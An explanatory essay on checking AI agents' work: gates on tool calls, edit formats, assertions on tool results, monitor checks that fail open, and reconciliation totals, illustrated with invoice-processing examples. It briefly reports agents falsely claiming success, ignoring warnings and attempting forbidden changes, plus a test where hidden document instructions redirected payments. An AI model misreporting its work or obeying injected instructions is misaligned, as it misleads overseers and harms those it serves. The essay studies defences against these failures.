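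However, compiling shows only that the statement in the code has been proved, and somebody has to confirm that this statement is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed, since no proof of a false statement compiles. A statement that is true but weaker than the theorem is more dangerous, because its proof does compile. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees only "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it does.

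An expert can often read the statement quickly, but not always. In a recent machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The machine has checked the proof, but someone still has to check the definitions, which determine what the proof is worth.

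### Checks that nobody makes

People may skip a check even when it is easy and well targeted. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined code repositories that contain pull requests by agents. The share that merged all of these requests without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The study has no comparison group of projects without agents, and it identifies agents by their accounts, so it can miss code that people wrote with AI and submitted as their own. The trend is encouraging, but a recorded review may still be cursory.

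*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating a task keeps getting cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of human verification depends on scarce experts and on how long results take to appear. A company that waits for its experts loses the savings from automation, so it is tempted to deploy the work unchecked and let hidden risks build up.

The third premise is most likely to hold when a program acts on the result. A byte comparison can block a merge at any hour, while a reviewer may be busy. An agent can also ignore a warning that is only advice, as most agents did in the API experiments by Dip and colleagues.

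### Making a task cheaper to check

A great deal of office work falls outside the argument for starting with easy checks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. These tests show that a gap exists, but finding out whether it is growing will take the repeated rounds they plan. Wei's law predicts that the gap should grow as long as training favours tasks that a program can score.

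But people can change this ratio by changing the task. NOTA6 notes that a competition problem becomes easy to check once somebody has prepared the answer, as does a program once somebody has written thorough tests. Heumann's team postponed modernising the game and aimed only to reproduce its original behaviour, so any difference in behaviour was a bug.

Checking smaller units also helps. *rethinking verifiability*, an essay on kinds of verifiable problems, observes that parts of a problem can be verifiable at their own level and suggests that agents could create such checks as they work. If each of the month's 1,000 invoice entries has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that they are all correct is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, about 2 in a billion. A single check on the whole month would almost always fail, and entering everything again by hand would take 50 hours. With a check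 on each entry, the clerk redoes only the 18 wrong entries it catches, which takes 54 minutes. However, these checks miss some errors that involve more than one entry. If the agent enters one invoice twice, both entries match the invoice.

The form of the output also affects how easy it is to check. If the agent reports "I've entered the March invoices from Keller, and everything looks fine", a person has to open the ledger to find out what it did. If it returns a row for each invoice with the supplier, number, amount and due date, a program can easily compare the rows with the supplier's statement.

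When a person still has to check the work, the agent can attach the evidence. For example, the harness could show the clerk each amount beside a cropped image of the same line on the original invoice. The clerk would no longer have to find the document, so the check might take 5 seconds instead of 30, which would lower the ratio from 1/6 to 1/36. The image has to come from the invoice, and the agent's explanation of why the amount is right is better left out. In Heumann's project, the reviewer accepted wrong code because of such explanations.

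## Checks on an action before it takes effect

A payment that has left the bank is much harder to correct than a wrong ledger entry, so any check on it should run before the harness sends the payment. Several recent studies call a program that runs such a check a gate. It sits between the agent and the tool and either allows or rejects each request.

### How a gate works

Suppose the agent is about to enter an invoice from the supplier Keller a second time. Comparing each entry with its invoice wouldn't reveal the mistake. A gate can catch it by requiring, before the agent adds the entry, that the ledger has none with the same supplier and invoice number.

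1. The agent requests the ledger tool, with the supplier Keller, the invoice number 4417 and the amount 1,480 euros.
2. The harness holds the request back and looks up Keller's invoices in the ledger.
3. A fixed rule rejects the request if one of them has the number 4417, and otherwise allows it.
4. If the rule allows the request, the harness runs the tool as usual. If not, the tool never runs, and the model receives a reason in place of a result, such as "The ledger already has Keller 4417, dated 3 March. No entry made."
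5. The model reads the reason and chooses another step, such as moving on to the next invoice.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write the rule as a function:

gate(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gates change nothing and call no model, so the same request in the same state always gets the same answer. They take facts from the database, not from the conversation. In one of the airline tasks, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

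When a fact is missing, the wording of a rule can determine whether an action goes ahead. "Pay only if the supplier is on the approved list" stops the payment if the list fails to load, but "don't pay if the supplier is on the blocked list" lets it through. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns written policies into gates, favoring the first form for rules about confirmation and authorization. Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice for gates that crash. The harness records the error and runs the call anyway, so a crash can't block correct work, but the gate gives no protection until somebody reads the record.

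### Design by contract

Preconditions go back to research in the 1960s on proving programs correct. Bertrand Meyer built on that research in the 1980s with design by contract, which he developed along with the programming language Eiffel. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software* explains it with an airline ticket. The passenger must arrive at least five minutes before departure, bring acceptable baggage and pay the fare. In return, the airline must bring the passenger to Chicago, but it has no obligation to a passenger who arrives late. In software, the calling program must meet the precondition, and the called routine must then deliver the postcondition.

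*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) treats a broken precondition as a bug in the caller. Programmers turn the checks on mainly to find such bugs, and fix the caller until the checks stop failing. When the caller is a language model, nobody can fix it this way, so the agent's harness has to keep the checks running in production.

Meyer also argued against checking the same condition in both the caller and the routine, because redundant checks add code that can itself go wrong. That advice still applies if the tool reliably enforces a rule. If it doesn't, the harness is the natural place to enforce the rule, since the model can't be relied on to follow it.

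Meyer also warns that when programs run in parallel, a condition can hold when the caller tests it but no longer hold when the routine runs. If a clerk enters Keller's invoice between the gate's lookup and the agent's entry, the ledger ends up with a duplicate that passed the gate. Making the lookup and the entry a single database transaction prevents this, because nothing can happen between them.

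### Tools that accept any well-formed call

The customer-service tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) are designed to enforce some rules and leave others to the agent. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the agent fills in how many bags the customer has to pay for, and the airline tool accepts that number even if it contradicts the free baggage policy.

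Reddy and colleagues call a tool "policy-permissive" if it accepts any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. When a retail agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped, the tool rejects the request and nothing changes, so the failure is visible. When an airline agent requests a cancellation that the policy forbids, the tool carries it out and reports success. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) point out in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* that the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking API doesn't check the cancellation rules.

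A company that owns the tool should usually put the rule in the tool itself, so that the rule also applies to other programs and human users. A gate is useful when the tool belongs to someone else or is too risky to change.

### Results on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues tested four gates on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. The gates blocked ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent hadn't read first. A run counted as a success if the final records were right.

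| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The result for the small model is reliable for these tasks, because the repetition produced almost the same gain. The success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1% on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call. On the other 24 it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

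The gain for gpt-5.2 is less certain because nobody has repeated that test and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates rejected calls in 43 of its 250 runs, so even a much stronger model still attempted forbidden changes.

Without gates, 78% of the small model's failures were wrong final records with no tool error. That figure can include runs in which the agent made no change and said so, which are not silent errors. Advani searched the closing messages of other models and found false claims of success in 45% of airline failures. A gate can't help when the agent never attempts a needed change.

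The benchmark was another source of error. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set, but they tested the gates on the same tasks they had chosen them for. A fairer test would keep the gates fixed and use new tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also used the 50 airline tasks, but tested their own gate on different models. The success rate rose from 39% to 54% for a model with 235 billion parameters. It didn't change for a smaller model, which rarely broke the policy, so the gate had few errors to block.

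### Some gates are wrong

An exact rule can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the rejection as correct if the solution didn't make the change the call would have made. They also removed each of five gates in turn.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
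| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic-economy rules | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The four gates in the main test included the baggage gate, which was nearly always wrong. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain. That gate's precision makes this plausible, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points. The drop should have been much larger if the gate accounted for most of a 12-point gain, unless the other gates block many of the same calls. Removing the passenger gate raised success even though all nine of its rejections were correct. Differences this small may be due to chance, but a correct rejection doesn't always help the agent finish. On one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

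Yu and colleagues got worse rules when they let a language model write them. The model turned a retail clause about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the rule. A simple program found structural defects of this kind in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. It needed only the rules, the tools' schemas, a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and a table of the arguments each condition reads.

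Other rules run without error but enforce the wrong condition. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over runs recorded before the gate existed. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. An accounts department could likewise test a new gate on last month's invoices before switching it on. If the gate would have rejected hundreds of correct payments, its rule is probably wrong.

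### Where gates add little

Reddy and colleagues also tested a set of gates on eight retail tasks, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. With the gates, 37 of 64 runs succeeded, compared with 40 of 64 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made the gates block corrected second attempts that the tools would have accepted.

Yu and colleagues also found no gain in retail success, but their gate reduced the share of the agent's changes that broke the retail policy from 30.8% to 6.9%. The gate mostly rejected changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. The benchmark's score can't detect a missing confirmation, because the final records are the same whether or not the agent asked first, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 239 retail runs without the gate that counted as successes, 52 contained a violation.

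The size of the improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes, the retail violation rate falls from 13.6% to 5.3%. Under the strict reading, the airline violation rate falls from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent made 116 changes with the gate, compared with 353 without it. Making fewer changes didn't reduce the agent's useful work, since the share of successful runs rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though for single attempts that rise could be due to chance.

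### Instructions, gates and model judges

A simpler remedy would be to state the rules more forcefully in the prompt. Reddy and colleagues didn't test this, but Zhang and colleagues ran a related experiment. Their agent had to carry out the steps of a project on request, each step once and in a permitted order. Given only the conversation, a 235-billion-parameter model completed 38% of ten-step projects without an error. An accurate checklist in every turn raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction such as "already done" raised it to 84%. Adding a gate raised it to 98%.

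The last figure reflects the gate more than the model, because a script with no memory that tried to carry out every request scored 99% behind the same gate. When the model could reason before each turn, the difference between instructions and the gate was no longer significant. Instructions can therefore be enough for a capable model, but only a gate works when the model ignores them.

A gate needs a rule that code can decide. *PROBE* (2026) sets 20 policies for a flight-booking assistant, and plain code can decide 16 of them, such as passenger limits and connection times. The other four require judging language, such as whether the assistant suggested a round trip. *PolicyGuard* (2026) puts a language model at the same point. The model reads the dialogue before each call that changes a record, and if it blocks the call, it tells the agent how to fix the problem. In a reconstruction of that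 system by Yu and colleagues, runs took 74% longer on average, while their own gate made each decision in microseconds.

Enforcing a model's judgement can also do harm. In another benchmark used by Zhang and colleagues, the agent has to recognise from free text when an action is due. The smaller agent did worse with a gate that enforced a model's reading of the text than with the plain transcript.

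### Exact checks and coverage-limited checks

Some checks on shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, are exact, while others depend on an incomplete reference. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth of the commands were valid. The rest were split equally among four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, a long option the program doesn't have (such as `--colour`), and a short option it doesn't have (such as `-q`).

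The checker uses the shell to check that the command's syntax is valid and that the program exists. Then it looks up each option in a list extracted from the program's help text. Together, these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

The first two checks are exact. They caught every error of their two kinds and rejected no valid command. Those errors make up half of the detection target only because Althoubi created equal numbers of each kind of error, so their share in real work could be much larger or smaller. The option check is coverage-limited because it compares the command with a reference that may have gaps. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the extraction had missed.

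Althoubi reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.0% by having the checker abstain on a particularly ambiguous form of option. The detection rate stayed the same, but only because none of the artificial errors had that form. Like Dip and colleagues, Althoubi proposes blocking an action only when an exact check fails. Suspicious options would only trigger a warning, so the incomplete list couldn't stop valid work.

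If invalid commands are rare in ordinary use, the share of false alarms would be much larger than in this benchmark. Many of the invalid commands would have failed visibly without any check, since the shell prints an error when a program doesn't exist. The check helps most when a command has several parts and the first would have changed something before the second failed.

### An edit that lands one line too high

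Edits to files show more clearly how an action can go wrong in silence. In this example, an agent reads three lines of a settings file for the payment program:

```
11  currency = "EUR"
12  approval_limit = 5000
13  batch_size = 50
```

The agent wants to lower the limit to 2,000, so it asks for line 12 to become `approval_limit = 2000`. But in the meantime a colleague has added a comment at the top of the file, and every line has moved down by one. After the edit, the file reads:

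```
12  approval_limit = 2000
13  approval_limit = 5000
14  batch_size = 50
```

The editing tool reports that it replaced one line, and the file is still valid Python. But the second assignment overrides the first, so the limit is still 5,000. The currency setting is gone, which will cause an error only when the program tries to use it.

If the agent instead asks to replace the text `approval_limit = 5000` with `approval_limit = 2000`, the tool finds the right line even if it has moved. If the colleague has changed the limit to 4,000, the tool finds no match and returns an error, and the agent can reread the file.

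Althoubi tested this difference on 640 edits to 224 Python files. For each edit, Althoubi determined the correct result in advance, then changed the indentation or shifted the lines before applying the edit. For each format, the table pools the results from whichever of these changes applied.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct | Visibly failed | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of the old code | 18% | 82% | 0% |
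| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| Closest match to the quotation | 98% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff, which quotes surrounding lines | 38–54% | 46–62% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

When a file's lines had shifted by one, nearly every edit by line number silently corrupted the file. Edits that named the function to replace were safer, but even in unchanged files, 12.7% of them replaced the wrong function because two functions had the same name.

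Quoting the code is safe only if the tool refuses an edit when the quotation matches more than one place. In Althoubi's tests, when the tool took the first match instead, about 2% of the quoted edits went wrong silently. The silent error rate of closest-match editing rose to 39% for edits with several parts, where each quotation was shorter. A stricter version accepts an approximate match only if it is close and clearly better than the next best. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but on changed files it completed only about half of the single-part edits, compared with 98% for closest-match editing.

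We don't know how often files shift like this in real work. Althoubi created the shifts artificially and examined only nine edits from a real model, all of them valid. But an agent can easily cause a shift itself by adding a line in one edit and using the old line numbers in the next.

### Choosing a format that fails visibly

Both versions of the settings example used the same model and the same intended change. The error was visible only when the action used a quotation instead of a line number, because the tool could compare the quotation with the file.

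The same choice exists for payments. "Pay row 12 of the open invoices" pays the wrong supplier if somebody has sorted the list since the agent read it. With "Pay Keller, invoice 4417, 1,480 euros", the harness can find the invoice by its number, check the supplier and amount against the ledger, and refuse to pay if either differs. A tool's designer can require these fields in the schema so that the agent can't leave them out.

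Extra fields help only if they can differ from the record. If an agent copies the supplier and amount from the ledger just before paying, they will always match the ledger, even when the ledger is wrong.

### Permitted but wrong

That is why none of these gates would stop the payment of 1,840 euros for the invoice of 1,480 euros. The supplier is on the approved list, the ledger holds one entry, there is no earlier payment, and the amounts agree. Althoubi states that a check of this kind establishes whether an action can be carried out validly and unambiguously, not whether it is the right action. A gate also can't confirm that the bank then made the payment.

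Yu and colleagues tested a gate that allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or had paid before. In the test, documents contained hidden instructions to send money to an attacker. The gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 runs the agent wrongly sent the money to a familiar payee instead, which the rules permitted.

Stricter rules would catch more wrong payments but also block more correct ones. The existing rules already blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In the accounts department, the same rule would block payment of the first invoice from every new supplier until somebody approved the account.

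## Invariants and contracts on what a tool returns

A gate checks the agent's request, but the tool's answer can be wrong even when it has the right format and a success code. A tool might return a cached error page instead of the invoice text, a price of −1,480 euros, or a record that went out of date last week. The harness can catch such results with an assertion, a line of code that fails if the result lacks a stated property. The assertion should run before the model sees the result, because the fabrications that Kaynar and colleagues studied began when an agent first accepted damaged data, before any retry.

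### Right answers to the wrong question

In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial directory for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. Every query returned status 200, including those with mistakes. The correct query found 28,417 people. A query with `vice_president` where the API expects `vp` found 0, and one with a hyphen instead of a comma in the employee range found 160,884, the same number as a query with no range.

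If the records include company size, an assertion that each person's company has 51 to 200 employees would catch the ignored range. It can't catch the empty result, because an empty list has no entries that break the rule.

Whether a malformed call produces an error depends largely on how the API's documentation states the rule it breaks. When the schema contained a rule that a program can check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 malformed calls produced an error. When only a sentence described the rule, 44 of 61 calls failed silently. A shared validator checked calls before they reached any vendor's API, so the first result reflects what a validator can do with a good schema more than how careful the vendors are. In 2,501 public API documents, only 15% of the request parameters had any rule that a program could check.

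### Seven kinds of assertion

In this example, a tool reads Keller's invoice 4417 and returns a record with a net amount of 1,184 euros, VAT of 296 euros and a total of 1,480 euros. The table lists seven kinds of assertion on that record, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind | Assertion | A result that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Field present | The record has a due date | A record cut off halfway |
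| Type | The total is a number | "Service unavailable" as the total |
| Allowed values | The status is open, paid or disputed | The status "unknown" |
| Range | The total is above zero | −1,480 |
| Echo of the request | The record's number is 4417, as requested | A cached record for invoice 4416 |
| Date order | The due date isn't before the invoice date | An invoice of 3 March due on 4 February |
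| Arithmetic | Net amount plus VAT equals the total | 1,184 + 296 with a total of 1,840 |

A strong assertion lets few wrong values through. A check that the total is above zero accepts any positive number, while a check that it equals the net amount plus VAT accepts only 1,480. The second check would catch the two swapped digits, provided the tool reads all three amounts from the invoice. If the tool reads only the total and calculates the other two from it, a wrong total still passes.

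Relations between fields are also harder to find than properties of one field, since even a record with 20 fields has 190 pairs. *SATORI* (2025) describes a program that generates 17 kinds of assertion on API responses, all about single fields. Including relations in the evaluation would have meant labelling up to tens of thousands of candidates by hand for each API operation.

### Learning assertions from clean runs

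A program can also infer assertions from normal runs. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a tool that records a program's variables while it runs and reports properties that held every time, such as a variable staying constant, staying within a range, or depending linearly on another variable. These invariants are only "likely" because the next run could break them. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) reports an earlier test showing that the system could rediscover the known invariants of small programs.

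A later system, AGORA+, applies Daikon to recorded API responses. *MASTOR* (2026) points out that AGORA+'s findings depend on how varied the recordings are. If every recorded invoice is in euros, such a system can learn that the currency is always the euro and will then flag the first correct invoice in Swiss francs.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' tools. Its program reads fault-free recorded runs and accepts a property only if it held in every sample and enough samples supported it. The program also records which fields always appear and their types. The other properties need the following support.

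| Property | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| A field repeats an argument of the call | 2 calls |
| One date is never later than another | 2 results with readable dates |
| A number is always positive | 3 results |
| A text field takes values from a fixed set | 4 results with at most 8 different values, and a field name that suggests a category |
| One number is a linear function of another | 4 results with at least 3 different values |

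The linear relation needs at least three different values because any two points lie on a line. With only two invoices, the program could report a spurious linear relation between almost any two fields.

Even with enough samples, the learned relation can be narrower than the real rule. If all the recorded invoices carry 25% VAT, the program learns that the total is 1.25 times the net amount. It will then flag a correct invoice with a reduced tax rate, even though that invoice satisfies the real rule that net amount plus VAT equals the total.

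Dip and colleagues estimate the risk of such false alarms with a standard formula, the rule of succession. If a property held in all n clean examples, the estimated chance that the next correct result breaks it is:

estimated false-alarm rate = 1/(n + 2)

The formula gives an estimate of 20% with three examples and needs 98 examples to reach 1%. The harness withholds a result that fails a check only if the estimate for that check is at most 1%, and none of the learned checks met that limit. The formula is probably too pessimistic for a property such as a price being positive, because it ignores what people already know about prices.

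### How many faults the learned assertions catch

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their detector on ToolMaze, a benchmark that hides faults in the results of multi-step tool workflows. The detector flagged 79.6% of the hidden faults and 1.39% of the clean results. An earlier version that used only the tools' schemas flagged 55% of the faults and 18% of the clean results.

The difference in false alarms matters more than the difference in detection. At these rates, if 1,000 invoice records contained 20 errors, the learned version would raise about 16 correct alarms and 14 false ones, while the schema version would raise 11 correct alarms and 176 false ones.

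These rates are per tool result, and false alarms add up over a run. In a separate test, 14 of 114 clean runs (12%) had at least one false alarm.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also ran the detector on recorded responses from 427 real public tools. It learned from 45 responses per tool and flagged 0.80% of the responses it hadn't seen. Some of these were real failures, such as an "invalid ident" error that a flight tool returned inside a successful response. But 62% of the alarms were about an unexpected extra field, which is often harmless. The researchers didn't judge every alarm, so we don't know how many pointed to errors.

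### Faults that the detector wasn't built for

The 79.6% detection rate may be too high, because the benchmark's faults may resemble the properties the detector looks for. Panthi and Abdelfattah raise this problem, and they ran a second test with eight fault types based on the incidents in Wu's personal-assistant system. Whoever wrote these faults had seen Wu's classification and some sample data, but not the detector's list of properties. The detection rate fell to 46% with one model as the agent and 45% with another. The table combines these two results.

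| Fault | Flagged |
|---|---|
| A step that ran nothing but looked successful | 18 of 18 |
| Values shifted into neighbouring fields | 16 of 20 |
| An out-of-date state | 14 of 20 |
| An error message stripped of its cause | 7 of 19 |
| An error page in place of content | 6 of 20 |
| Unrelated material mixed into the content | 6 of 20 |
| One identifier replaced by another | 2 of 18 |
| Text cut off at a length limit | 0 of 16 |

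The detector does well when a fault puts an impossible value in a structured field, as when a shifted record can have a supplier's name where the amount belongs. An error page or half a paragraph in a text field is harder to detect because it is still text. The detector missed the cached error page, a standard example of a silent failure, in 14 of 20 cases.

This lower figure matters most to anyone installing such a detector, since real faults don't come from its list of properties. Wu's audit of 15 incidents supports this. In 12 of them, the existing checks failed because nobody had thought to check the property that went wrong. With 20 wrong records, a detection rate of 80% leaves 4 silent errors, and 46% leaves about 11.

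Even so, the 46% figure may not hold for other workflows, because the test used the eight fault types in roughly equal numbers and they all come from one system. If a workflow's tools mostly cut off long text, the detector could miss nearly every fault.

Task scores can hide the damage too. Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the corrupted value in 122 runs without the detector's warnings. In 27 of them, the value reached a later tool call or the final answer, but the benchmark still counted 17 of those 27 as successes. The warnings didn't change the completion rate in this test, although they raised it in the main ToolMaze test.

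### Checks on a model's reply

Programs also need assertions on what a language model returns, for example when an agent program asks a model whether a command is safe to run. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang et al., 2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model. For each call, an AI agent that couldn't see the code worked out which conditions it should meet, and a second agent extracted the conditions that the code enforced. A third agent compared the two lists, and human reviewers checked the work.

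In 82% of these places, the code runs checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% meet every condition on the expected list. The 5.3% sounds worse than it is, because a single gap counts as a failure. Programs met 37% of all the expected conditions, and a call typically needs about four. If each condition had an independent 37% chance of holding, only about 2% of calls would meet all four. It is more useful to know that 72% of the expected postconditions (conditions that must be true of the reply) have a gap. The expected lists also depend on judgement, and other analysts might require less.

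Many of the gaps exist because code checks the form of a reply more than its meaning. For example, it may check that a reply parses but not that the program offered the tool the reply names. Among mechanisms that run after the call, Weng and colleagues counted 557 that extract or tidy up the reply, 479 that handle errors or retry, and only 114 that compare a value with a list or a range. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic when the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer.

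Checks also tend to break when something else fails. In 146 gaps, across 128 calls in 30 of the 40 programs, the code handles an invalid reply by using a default or passing the failure on as a normal result. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, has an optional safety check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a policy. If the request fails or the reply is empty or unreadable, the code allows the call. Other parts of the program would block the call if the check crashed, but they receive an ordinary approval. In another 101 gaps, in 28 programs, the code runs the check on its main path but skips it on others.

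A team can find many of these gaps by feeding each check an empty reply, an unreadable one and a timeout, and seeing whether the action still goes ahead.

### Tools that don't do what they promise

An assertion also needs a correct account of what the tool should do, and the tool's own description may be wrong. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) turned tool descriptions into contracts and compared them with what the tools did. They confirmed seven defects among 34 data-changing tools in four agent benchmarks, and a problem in how one benchmark grades its tasks. They chose the benchmarks partly for defects they already knew about, so the counts don't show how common such defects are.

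The evidence is more complete for AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent security, because Bellibatlu and colleagues audited all 25 of its data-changing tools. At least 5 didn't behave as described. The true number could be higher, since the automatic checker detected only 11 of 51 defects the researchers deliberately inserted into real tools from the benchmarks.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent sends a change to a record, the tool returns a message saying the request was executed successfully, but no code makes the change. The benchmark's paper explains this simplification, but the agent never sees the explanation. The grader then treats the tool's message as evidence that the change happened. The published success rates on these tasks, which reach 71%, therefore measure only whether agents sent the right request.

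AgentDojo's car-rental tool leaves the end time out of the stored reservation but includes it in the success message. An echo assertion would pass because the message contains the requested end time, so only checking the stored reservation can reveal the error.

The audit also found two defects in τ²-bench. One tool adds mobile data to a suspended line, and another cancels a flight booking without releasing the seats. None of the benchmark's reference solutions triggers either defect, but an agent that approaches a task differently could.

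### Plausible, consistent and wrong

Some false results satisfy every assertion a harness could reasonably run. Dip and colleagues applied the kind of learned assertions that Panthi and Abdelfattah use to an API that returned plausible wrong counts. The assertions raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with a wrong count and in 6.2% of the clean runs, so an alarm was no evidence of a fault.

Better assertions of this kind wouldn't have helped much. Suppose the agent asks how many of Keller's invoices are unpaid, and the API ignores the supplier and returns 212, the number for all suppliers. The response contains only that number, which is positive and has the right type. A learned limit on Keller's unpaid invoices might catch 212, but it would miss a wrong count of 9 if Keller often has that many.

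The misread total of 1,840 euros also passes if the ledger stores no other amounts for the invoice. To expose either error, the workflow has to compare the result with something outside it. For the ignored supplier filter, this can be the results of extra queries to the same API.

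## Reconciliation totals

Assertions check the records that a tool returns, so they can't reveal an invoice that never reached the ledger. Accountants look for missing items with a reconciliation total, a count or sum that must come out the same when they compute it by two routes. An IBM manual for the 1130 computer, which read punched cards, already described the three common kinds: a count of documents, a sum of amounts, and a "hash total", which is a sum of numbers such as account codes. A hash total has no meaning of its own, but it changes if somebody mistypes a code.

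Banks still use hash totals. Every batch of payments in ACH, the US network for salaries and bills, ends with a record of the number of entries and the sum of the receiving banks' identification numbers, according to Thomson Reuters' *ACH company batch control record*.

### Totals for one month of invoices

Suppose the mail system counts 1,000 incoming invoices in March, and a clerk adds up their amounts before the agent starts. At the end of the month, a program adds up the agent's ledger entries and the invoices the agent rejected.

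| | Invoices | Euros |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 1,203,460 |
| Entered in the ledger | 998 | 1,201,120 |
| Rejected | 2 | 2,700 |
| Entered plus rejected | 1,000 | 1,203,820 |
| Difference from received | 0 | 360 |

The counts agree, but the money totals differ by 360 euros because the agent entered Keller's invoice for 1,480 euros as 1,840. The size of the difference is a clue. Swapping two neighbouring digits a and b always changes a number by a multiple of 9:

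(10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b)

Since 360 is 9 × 4 × 10, the clerk can look for an amount whose hundreds and tens digits differ by 4. This is only a hint, because about one in nine unrelated differences is also a multiple of 9.

The audit guidance in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Select Application Controls Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons's Sentry Database* (2003) recommends holding a batch whose totals disagree until someone finds the reason. Data may be missing, an amount may be wrong, or the clerk may have added up the invoices incorrectly. It also recommends comparing totals after each processing step. An agent's harness could compare totals for invoices received, entries requested and entries stored, and the first pair that disagrees would show where the error entered.

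If a monthly total doesn't match, the clerk has to search all 1,000 invoices, so smaller batches help. If 2% of entries are wrong, independently of each other, a batch of 10 has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of being correct. About 18 of the month's 100 batches would fail, and the clerk would recheck about 180 invoices, provided every error changes its batch's total.

If both sides have a full list with invoice numbers, a program can compare the lists line by line, which catches more errors than comparing totals. Totals are most useful when one side supplies only a count or a sum.

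### Errors that the totals miss

Double-entry bookkeeping adds another total by recording each invoice twice in the ledger, as an expense (a debit) and as a debt to the supplier (a credit), so total debits must equal total credits. In the table, the money total is the sum of the credits, and the hash total is the sum of the supplier numbers.

| Error | Count | Money total | Hash total | Debits = credits |
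|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice missing | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| One invoice entered twice | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| Wrong amount on both sides of the entry | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Wrong amount on the debit side only | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Right amount, wrong supplier | missed | missed | caught | missed |
| One invoice missing, another entered twice | missed | caught, unless the amounts are equal | caught, unless the supplier is the same | missed |
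| One amount 360 too high, another 360 too low | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Two invoices with their suppliers swapped | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| Invoice lost before anyone counted it | missed | missed | missed | missed |

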